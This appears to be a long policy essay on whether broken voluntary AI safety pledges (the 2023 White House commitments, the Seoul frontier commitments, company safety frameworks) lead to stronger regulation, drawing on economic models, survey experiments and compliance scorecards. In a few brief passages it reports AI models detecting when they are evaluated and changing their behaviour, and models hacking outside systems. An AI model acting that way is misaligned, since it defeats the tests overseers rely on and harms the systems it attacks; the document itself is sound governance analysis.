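# Do early failures of voluntary AI commitments lead to better regulation?

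## Voluntary commitments, how they fail, and how to tell whether a failure changed the rules

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company or an industry to limit its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Pledges are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes, applies and polices its own rules. External regulation consists of duties that a government or a court can enforce. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made many safety pledges. They have kept some, broken or missed others, and rewritten many. A missed deadline or a withdrawn policy seldom hurts anyone directly, but such failures matter for governance because governments presented some of the pledges as a stopgap until they could pass laws. Visible failures might speed up that legislation,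 or people might just get used to broken promises.

### The main pledges

The first large pledge came on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks, to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), to reward outsiders who report flaws, to make AI-generated pictures and sound recognisable as AI-generated, and to publish each model's abilities and limits. The last two commitments, on research into social harms and on uses such as cancer detection, were looser. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), described the pledge as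 "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant it to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies signed that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024. Because nobody had set up a way to check compliance, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to score the sixteen signatories on what the companies chose to publish, and the average score was 53 percent.

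The Seoul pledge had stricter written terms. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies, including Chinese and European ones, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.) The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain any change of approach publicly. Four more companies joined later.

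A safety framework is a company's published account of which AI dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it at any time. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, well before the Seoul summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

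Governments have kept collecting pledges since. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported one critic's complaint that risks delegates discussed urgently in the corridors were left out of the official outcome. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page pact, which President Donald Trump called "morally binding", calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

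### Four kinds of failure

A company can break a promise outright. The White House signatories promised that their red-teaming would address models' capacity to copy themselves. A year later, the news site Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it did assess its models for autonomous hacking skills, which could be considered a precursor. Even a fairly specific promise therefore leaves room for argument, though less than a vague one. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a reward scheme that excludes many flaws in the models still "arguably complies with the commitment" to reward people who report flaws.

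A missed deadline is easier to establish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had still not published the promised framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is consistent with that count. It shows six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, with no document, and two, IBM and Samsung, with documents of a different kind.

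An oversight body can collapse, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. A company can also rewrite or drop a policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company dropped its earlier unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. A rewrite counts as a failure when it weakens a commitment, and more clearly so if the company doesn't explain the change. Revising a policy is not in itself a failure, since the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they gave reasons.

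An incident is an event in which a product or system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not anyone broke a pledge. When OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026, that was an incident. Incidents and broken pledges often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one led to a new rule. If a company misses a deadline and loses control of a product around the same time, legislators who act are probably not responding to the missed deadline. The September 2026 accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, so on its own it is poor evidence about the effect of broken pledges. Officials can also respond to a new AI capability when there has been no breach or harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the White House briefly considered government review of models before release after Anthropic's Mythos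 model, in April 2026, proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

A low-stakes failure, such as a missed publication date, is arguably useful because it shows observers early, and without immediate harm to anyone, that a promise had nothing behind it. The Seoul commitments are a good example because they combine an easy promise, to publish a document by February 2025, with a very hard one, not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. Eight of twenty companies failed to keep the easy promise. That is some reason to doubt that companies will keep the hard one, though not a strong reason to doubt the largest developers, most of which did publish. But failures that do no immediate harm are also easy to ignore.

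### Two hypotheses

On the learning hypothesis, governments conclude from failures that promises are not enough. A pledge then works as a prototype, and its failure can show policy designers what to strengthen. Several people told Transformer that voluntary measures let policymakers see possible policies in action. Wang and colleagues concluded from their scores that future commitments should specify what evidence would show completion, fit what each company does, and be publicly verifiable. A breach also damages the industry's claim that it can govern itself and gives legislators who already wanted a law a concrete example. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

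On the resignation hypothesis, everyone learns to expect nothing. Companies see that a breach has few consequences. Officials who endorsed a pledge have reason to defend it, and the announcement itself can create what Wang and colleagues call an illusion of significant action. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to government testers before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the magazine asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given that record. Officials cited the new agreements reached in Seoul that day, which they said "speak for themselves". The harsher form of resignation is cynicism, in which people distrust companies but also believe regulation would not help, so demand for it falls.

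The hypotheses compete, but both could be true, since a state legislator may learn from a breach that leaves most voters indifferent. They could also both be wrong if broken pledges don't matter much and whether laws pass depends on elections, lobbying, incidents and new AI abilities.

### The outcome scale

Judging between these views requires a measure of what followed a failure, and the five-step scale below is a rough one. The examples illustrate the kind of outcome at each step, whether or not a broken pledge caused it.

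| Score | What followed | Example of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or weaker rules | President Trump's withdrawal of the Biden executive order on AI |
| 1 | A new or firmer pledge | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 |
| 2 | A legal duty to disclose | California's S.B. 53, September 2025 |
| 3 | A legal duty to meet a standard, checked from outside | The compulsory third-party evaluation in Illinois S.B. 315 |
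| 4 | An authority that can stop the activity | The US Food and Drug Administration's power to withdraw a medical device, AI-based devices included |

Some laws fall between two steps. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which is more than disclosure. But the company sets the standard, and CSIS notes that the final text makes outside auditors optional, so the law falls at the upper end of step 2. The score counts only what governments adopted, so it excludes S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill that included a duty concerning the full shutdown of dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and according to CSIS none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that provision.

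A higher score means stronger rules, but not necessarily wiser ones. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. This could be read as prudence or as regulatory capture, and the scale doesn't distinguish between them. Strong rules also don't always work. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If so, a compulsory evaluation at step 3 could certify a model that behaves well only under test. The steps are also unequal in size. Moving from a pledge to a disclosure duty may be a much larger or smaller political change than moving from step 3 to step 4. Rost, who grades six AI governance arrangements on a four-point scale, concedes that another analyst could reasonably differ on borderline ratings, and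 the same is true of the scores here.

### Four tests of cause

A law that follows a failure may have been passed for unrelated reasons. Political scientists study small sets of cases like these through structured, focused comparison, asking the same questions about each case. The comparison here uses four questions.

Timing is the easiest to check. The failure has to become public before officials start work on the rule, not just before they finish it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 fails this test. The fact sheet of 21 July 2023, available in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), shows that the administration was already working on the order the day it announced the pledge, so a breach of the pledge cannot have prompted it. A year later, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional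 Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), officials treated the pledge as a foundation rather than a failure, describing the order as having "built on" the commitments.

One sign that a failure changed the rules is that lawmakers cited it in bill texts, hearings or signing statements. A citation is better evidence than the failure merely coming before the law, but legislators also cite recent failures to support bills they already wanted. A citation counts for more when a former opponent gives the failure as a reason for changing sides.

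Another test is whether the new rule fixes what failed. Under S.B. 53, a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, which appears to respond directly to companies quietly rewriting their frameworks. The fix is incomplete because, as Zhu (2026) observes in *Silent Revision*, neither California nor the European Union requires the company to identify each change, so a developer can give a general justification without mentioning a weakened clause. This test can also mislead. The successful state laws mirror what companies were already doing, so a duty to publish a framework may just as easily write twelve kept promises into law as correct the failure to keep eight others.

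The remaining method is to compare similar places where either the failure or the law was absent. Federal and California lawmakers could see the same breaches, but California legislated on frontier models and the federal government did not, so failures are not sufficient to produce regulation. They are not necessary either, because the European Union was already reworking its AI Act to cover generative models in 2023, before most of the pledges had time to fail. Failures could still have contributed to regulation, which is the most that anyone could expect to find.

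None of this proves that a failure changed the rules. Rost says the six arrangements in that study can help identify patterns but can't support causal inference, and the same is true of a handful of regulatory histories. A case that passes all four tests is a good candidate for a real effect, but one that passes only the timing test should be presumed a coincidence until someone shows otherwise.

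### The failures nobody remembers

Selection bias is the largest threat to any answer. Histories of regulation tend to start with a law and look back for its causes, so they record the failures that preceded laws and leave out the broken promises that had no consequences. Anyone who collects the famous examples will therefore find that failures usually lead to regulation, even if ninety-nine in a hundred led to none.

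Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions of AI companies' frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict count, a reader relying on the company's own account of the changes could not have identified 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. xAI gave no account of its four revisions, and on nine occasions companies changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that commitments are often worded too loosely for outsiders to determine whether a company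 has kept them.

Leaving out forgotten failures makes the learning hypothesis look stronger than it should, because a breach that people saw and did nothing about is evidence against it. Hidden failures are different because governments had nothing to respond to. They count against pledges as an early warning, but they are little evidence of how governments behave once warned.

The best available remedy is to start from failures rather than laws, fix the list before looking at what followed, and keep the failures that led to no change in the rules. Rost took similar precautions, setting the criteria for choosing cases before rating them and examining the results with and without AI laboratories' voluntary commitments, the case critics would be most likely to say biased the outcome. Even a list made this way favours failures that a journalist or researcher happened to record.

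## How a voluntary pledge holds off regulation, and what changes when it breaks

The effect of a broken pledge depends partly on what the pledge did while people still believed in it. Companies may restrain themselves to save money, to attract customers, or to reduce the demand for a stricter law. Economists usually call the last of these preemption, but forestalling is a less confusing word, because preemption is also the American legal term for a federal rule that overrides state laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a technical director at the appliance makers' trade association, who openly advised industries that want to escape regulation to "move faster than the government".

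### The forestalling game

Maxwell and colleagues turned that idea into a three-stage game, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. Their example is pollution. In the first stage, the companies in an industry choose how much pollution, if any, to prevent voluntarily. Consumers then see that choice and decide whether to enter politics. Entering takes a lot of effort even before any lobbying starts, because people have to learn what the pollution does to them, work out which remedies would help, and agree on a strategy. If they enter, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. In the last stage, the companies make and sell their products under both the voluntary and the compulsory controls.

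The companies can reason backwards through these stages. They can estimate what law consumers would win by organising and what the fight would cost. Consumers stay out of politics as long as

U(voluntary controls) ≥ U(all controls after a campaign) − lobbying cost − organising cost,

where U is what the controls are worth to a consumer once higher prices are taken off. If forestalling is cheaper for the companies than a political fight, their best choice is the weakest voluntary control that satisfies this condition. Consumers who stay out save both political costs, so they will often settle for controls weaker than the law they could have won.

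How much companies have to pledge therefore depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. When the cost is very high, consumers would stay out of politics anyway, so companies have no reason to promise anything. Maxwell and colleagues call such consumers "blockaded". As the cost falls, companies have to offer more. If it falls far enough, they may offer nothing and fight the law instead, because no pledge they could afford would stop consumers from organising. Companies that cannot coordinate are also less able to forestall regulation, since each would prefer its rivals to pay.

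The theory implies that a greater threat of law produces more self-restraint. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation limited them. They measured the threat in each state by membership per head of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects who joins. States with higher membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. This fits the theory, but membership is an indirect measure of the threat of law, and well-organised environmentalists might also shame a factory into cleaning up without any threat of legislation.

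The chemical reductions were not purely voluntary either. A 1986 law had forced companies to publish their releases, which made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. That law belongs at step 2 of the outcome scale, a duty to disclose. In the model, such a duty strengthens pledges by making the threat of further law more believable. The disclosure duties in California's S.B. 53 could have a similar effect, but only if campaigners can understand what AI companies publish.

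Companies in the model cannot break their pledges, which is a large gap for studying broken pledges. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary controls bind the company, for example because it has built them into its plant or has sold an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. An AI company that can rewrite its safety framework at any time has given up much less. The model's most favourable conclusion about self-regulation also depends on this assumption. Under certain conditions, consumers and companies both do better with a pledge that prevents a law than with a law and no pledge, because they avoid the expense of a political fight. But consumers do better only if the company keeps its pledge.

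### Delay

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models self-regulation, public regulation and boycotts together over time. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts companies. If there is an active regulator, they do so to forestall regulation, and companies gain while activists lose. In an earlier version of the model, activists respond to an active regulator by starting and continuing boycotts to make regulation more likely.

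For a company, a pledge can succeed even if it later collapses, because the company operates without a law for as long as the pledge holds one off. Congress has still not passed a law to replace the White House pledge of 2023. Nobody can say how much of that delay the pledge caused, since Congress might well have done nothing without it. But AI changes so quickly that even a short delay can cover several generations of models.

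### A worked illustration

A much simplified calculation can put a breach back into the story. It leaves out the companies' lobbying and treats the public as a single decision-maker. Let M be the benefit of a law, v the benefit of the pledge as people believe it to work, p the believed chance that a campaign for the law would win, and c the cost of organising one. If a campaign fails, the pledge stays in place. Organising is then worth pM + (1 − p)v − c, and doing nothing is worth v, so the public organises if

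p(M − v) > c.

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | M | v | p | c | p(M − v) | Does the public organise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.0 | Yes |
| People believe the pledge | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.0 | No, but only just |
| Someone exposes the pledge as weak | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 6.4 | Yes |
| The exposure also makes people doubt they could win | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.2 | No |
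| As above, but the exposure makes organising cheaper | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
| People doubt they could win, but an incident reveals a bigger problem | 13 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | Yes |

A pledge that people believe to be worth 5 is just enough to prevent a campaign. If a journalist then shows that it is worth only 2, the left side rises from 4 to 6.4 and the public organises, as the learning hypothesis predicts. But if the same story also convinces people that companies always get their way, and p drops to 0.4, the left side is 3.2 and nobody organises, as the resignation hypothesis predicts. The same failure can therefore lead to a law or to nothing, depending on how likely people still think they are to win. With these numbers, they organise only if p is above 0.5.

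Resignation would also make pledges unnecessary. At p = 0.4, the expected benefit of a campaign is only 0.4 × 10 = 4, too little to prompt one even if the pledge were worth nothing, so the companies could withdraw it. People in this position are the blockaded consumers of the original model, except that they stay out of politics because they have lost hope of winning, not because campaigning is too expensive.

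If people keep their hopes, the companies can try to head off the campaign with a better pledge, which would count as step 1 on the outcome scale. To do that, they need to bring v back to 5, which is harder the second time. If the public now expects companies to deliver only half of what they promise, they would have to promise 10, as much as the law would deliver. A company in that position has a reason to accept outside checks, since verification may burden it less than doubling its promise.

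The table also suggests why incidents might produce laws more reliably than low-stakes failures do. A missed deadline mostly lowers v. An incident can also raise M, because people learn that the underlying problem is worse than they had thought. A breach that nobody notices doesn't change what the public does. In the second row, if the pledge is really worth 2 but people still believe it is worth 5, the public doesn't organise and receives 2, when organising would have brought it 4.4 on average.

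The illustration's obvious weakness is that it assumes a single public. A state legislator with a bill ready has a low c and may have a high p, while a voter reading the same article might not know what to do about it.

### Whether pledges reduce the demand for law

The models assume that people who hear about a pledge want a law less. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this experimentally by telling voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted. The issues included a possible ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The result for officials is perhaps the most important, because a pledge that satisfies the people who write the rules can hold off regulation even if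 voters never hear of it.

In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported that programmes had this effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that the effect was strongest when all of them joined. Either way, an industry that wants to forestall a law needs its laggards to sign, which gives the laggards some bargaining power and gives everyone a reason to keep the terms easy.

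It is less clear how people would judge a pledge's breadth once companies start to break it. Many of the Seoul signatories missed their deadline, so the industry looks united on the list of signatories but not to someone who checks the documents. The experiments varied who joined a programme, so they don't show whether people would judge breadth by who signed or by who complied. They also don't show whether people would regard a pact among the largest developers, such as the six-signatory White House accord of 2026, as covering the industry.

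Pledges can also increase public support for regulation. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) report two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that announced changes in corporate practice can have this effect, although it depended on a person's politics. They had considered two possibilities. People might want a law less after companies act, because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or they might want it more, because the companies' action alerts them to an issue that needs regulation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements to persuade the public.

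In the illustration, a pledge can raise M as well as v. If a pledge worth 5 also persuades people that a law would be worth 12 rather than 10, then p(M − v) is 5.6 and the public organises because of the pledge, even though no one has broken it.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practices the companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme. A pledge could therefore raise support for a law that requires no more than the pledge does, while reducing support for anything stricter. That would fit the success of the more modest state AI bills, but it remains a conjecture. The studies also differed in their issues and participants, and the state bills could have passed or failed for many other reasons.

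If the conjecture is right, a pledge may not have to fail before it can lead to regulation. A pledge that most companies keep might be the easiest to codify, since those companies have little to lose from a law that requires what they already do. A broken pledge would be more useful to legislators who want a law stricter than the original pledge.

### Why pledges without sanctions change so little

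Companies in an industry share a reputation, which gives them a reason to make promises together and a temptation to break them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, rather than the individual company. A company that does the minimum still benefits from everyone else's efforts (free riding). Poor performers may join to look like good ones (adverse selection), and once they have joined, they may do little of the work that outsiders cannot see (moral hazard).

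Some scholars think an industry can control these problems without formal penalties, because executives can embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting, new norms can take hold inside companies, and members can learn better methods from each other. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a good test of this view. American chemical companies created it in October 1989, after a decade of declining public approval. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

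Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which covered more than a hundred management practices. The codes did not specify results. A company had to reduce waste continually, for instance, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

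In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. They used the releases that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each facility on how far it was above or below that level.

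The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They were also dirtier than others in their line of business. Adverse selection would explain this, but so would the companies with the most to learn joining to learn. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, a method that can only detect a change among companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

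Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, and so looked dirtier than they were. Releases are only part of what the codes covered, and members might have done better on emergency planning or worker safety. The industry as a whole also reduced its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox found that the improvement sped up after 1990 among companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their old pace. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, membership protected companies from pressure that might have made them cleaner.

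The study is often relevant to arguments about broken promises, but few of these companies had clearly broken one. The codes were so loose that a company could follow them and change very little. AI safety frameworks leave companies similar freedom, although a commitment to publish a document by a given date is much easier to break than a commitment to keep improving.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of American nuclear plants, which other research had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business'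 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. There are few leading AI developers, as there were few nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely, and no US federal regulator backs their frameworks in the same way.

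The industry made a firmer pledge after the bad news about Responsible Care. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced its earlier codes with a modernised management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. According to King, a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. The evidence is mixed by the tests of cause set out earlier. King and Lenox had noticed the industry moving towards outside verification before their paper appeared, so the paper cannot have started that change. The security programme does not correct a failure to reduce emissions, and it may owe more to the attacks of September 2001. The outcome belongs at step 1.

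### What people do when they learn a pledge is hollow

Malhotra and colleagues, and Dana and Nadler, measured how people respond to company announcements. The two hypotheses also concern what happens after a company breaks its pledge. Demand for a law might not return to its level before the pledge. It could end up higher if people feel cheated, or lower if they give up.

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) came closer to testing a breach, using a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019. Half the survey concerned supermarkets' plastic packaging and half emissions from the cars that importers sell. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the industry's voluntary measures, including the supermarkets' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. A third group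 read the same text as the second group, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective than people who read the neutral text did, and they were more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. But their support for a law hardly changed. Their support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only about the pledge, a difference significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and their support for direct regulation did not differ significantly. In the terms of the illustration, v fell substantially and the demand for law stayed about the same.

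One reason may be that the pledge text by itself had not significantly reduced support for a law in either industry, so exposing the pledge could not restore much support. Many participants also wanted regulation already. Among those who read the neutral text, support for a law against disposable products averaged 5.11 out of 7, which left limited room for it to rise. In the plastic case, those who read the accusation also put more responsibility on consumers, perhaps because they concluded that shoppers would have to solve the problem if supermarkets wouldn't.

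The effects also differed by people's politics and concern for the environment. Among people on the left and those who cared most about the environment, reading about the pledge lowered support for regulation, and reading the accusation did not raise it above the neutral group's level. People on the right and those less concerned about the environment became more supportive after reading the accusation. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, so these patterns are only suggestive. If they hold elsewhere, exposing a weak pledge would mainly win over people who had not wanted a law and do less to mobilise those who had. That matters because an opponent who changes sides can help a bill more than another supporter can.

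The experiment differs from a broken AI promise in several ways. The magazine article accused the companies of making shallow and misleading claims, but did not show that they had missed a deadline they had set themselves. Participants read one text and answered at once, whereas real breaches accumulate over years. Kolcava also measured what people wanted, but not whether they thought they could get it. In the illustration, learning and resignation differ in how likely people think they are to win. A survey that measures only support for a law cannot detect a change in that belief, because someone can favour a law, expect it never to pass and do nothing.

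Kolcava concluded that short-term shifts in public opinion are unlikely to discipline companies, and recommended that governments set ambitious targets and deadlines and provide for compulsory rules if companies miss them. Under such a law, campaigners would have to organise only once, before the failure, while they still had some hope of winning. A company that broke its promise would then face rules whether or not anyone was angry. But someone would still have to show that the company had missed the target, which might be impossible if the promise was as loosely worded as many AI commitments are.

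## How broken AI pledges are noticed and counted

People can notice a broken pledge only if it was precise enough to be clearly broken and there is public evidence of what the company did. Someone then has to compare the two and tell people who can act on the result, such as legislators or large customers. Rost applies a similar test of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe a company's conduct and that a competent body can make the company justify it and impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices passes this test. AI pledges have mostly had no such body, nor regular official checks like those the European Commission organised for platforms' removal of hate speech, so academics, journalists and small nonprofits have done most of the checking.

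### Scores for the White House pledge

The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough of these checks. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the official text. Examples include whether a company uses outside red-teamers and whether it includes its AI systems in its reward scheme for reporting flaws. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

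OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The sixteen companies' scores average 52.5 percent. Wang and colleagues report 52 percent in their published abstract and 53 or 54 percent in other versions, a trivial difference. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 40 percent.

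The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three available points each. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that must be an error, because with eleven companies at zero and the other five at two points or fewer, the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.

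A zero on this rubric means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company might also protect its weights well but not say how, since a description of its defences could help a thief. The 17 percent therefore shows how little outsiders can learn about weight security, not how many companies neglect it.

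The rubric can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no pictures or sound scored full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, partly because they thought it fair for each company to control its own score. As a result, a company could raise its score just by publishing more. The Washington Post's report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

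A legislator can learn from the study that nobody outside the companies knows whether they kept most of the pledge. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, which is step 2 of the outcome scale, but a weaker one for a compulsory safety standard, because it doesn't show that the companies behaved badly.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced grades for the original sixteen signatories. It judged that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

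METR asked a simpler question, whether a company had published a safety framework at all. It counted twelve that had in March 2025, and still twelve that December: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories, so six signatories failed by METR's measure, compared with ten by The Midas Project's. Both figures are defensible. Meta and xAI, for example, had each published something, but The Midas Project did not think it covered everything they had promised.

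Besides Mistral and Zhipu, the companies with no framework on METR's list were 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The number of companies with a framework on the list did not rise between March and December, which suggests that bad publicity put little pressure on those that had missed the deadline.

### Late and missing reports

Two further lapses in 2025 involved documents that companies had promised to publish. In late March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card, the report that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identified three sets of promises that the omission appeared to break: the White House commitments, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the Seoul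 commitments. Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had still not published one, and it did not answer questions about whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model.

Google's reply was hard to refute because the White House commitments required a report on each major new model but set no deadline. A company could publish late and still say it had kept its word. Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly published its report on its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch.

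xAI did set itself a deadline. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that the date had passed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, brought the lapse to a wider audience on the news site TechCrunch. According to AIChief's *Elon Musk's xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, the company gave no official explanation. In July it released its Grok 4 model without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. A fuller framework followed in August, and the current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

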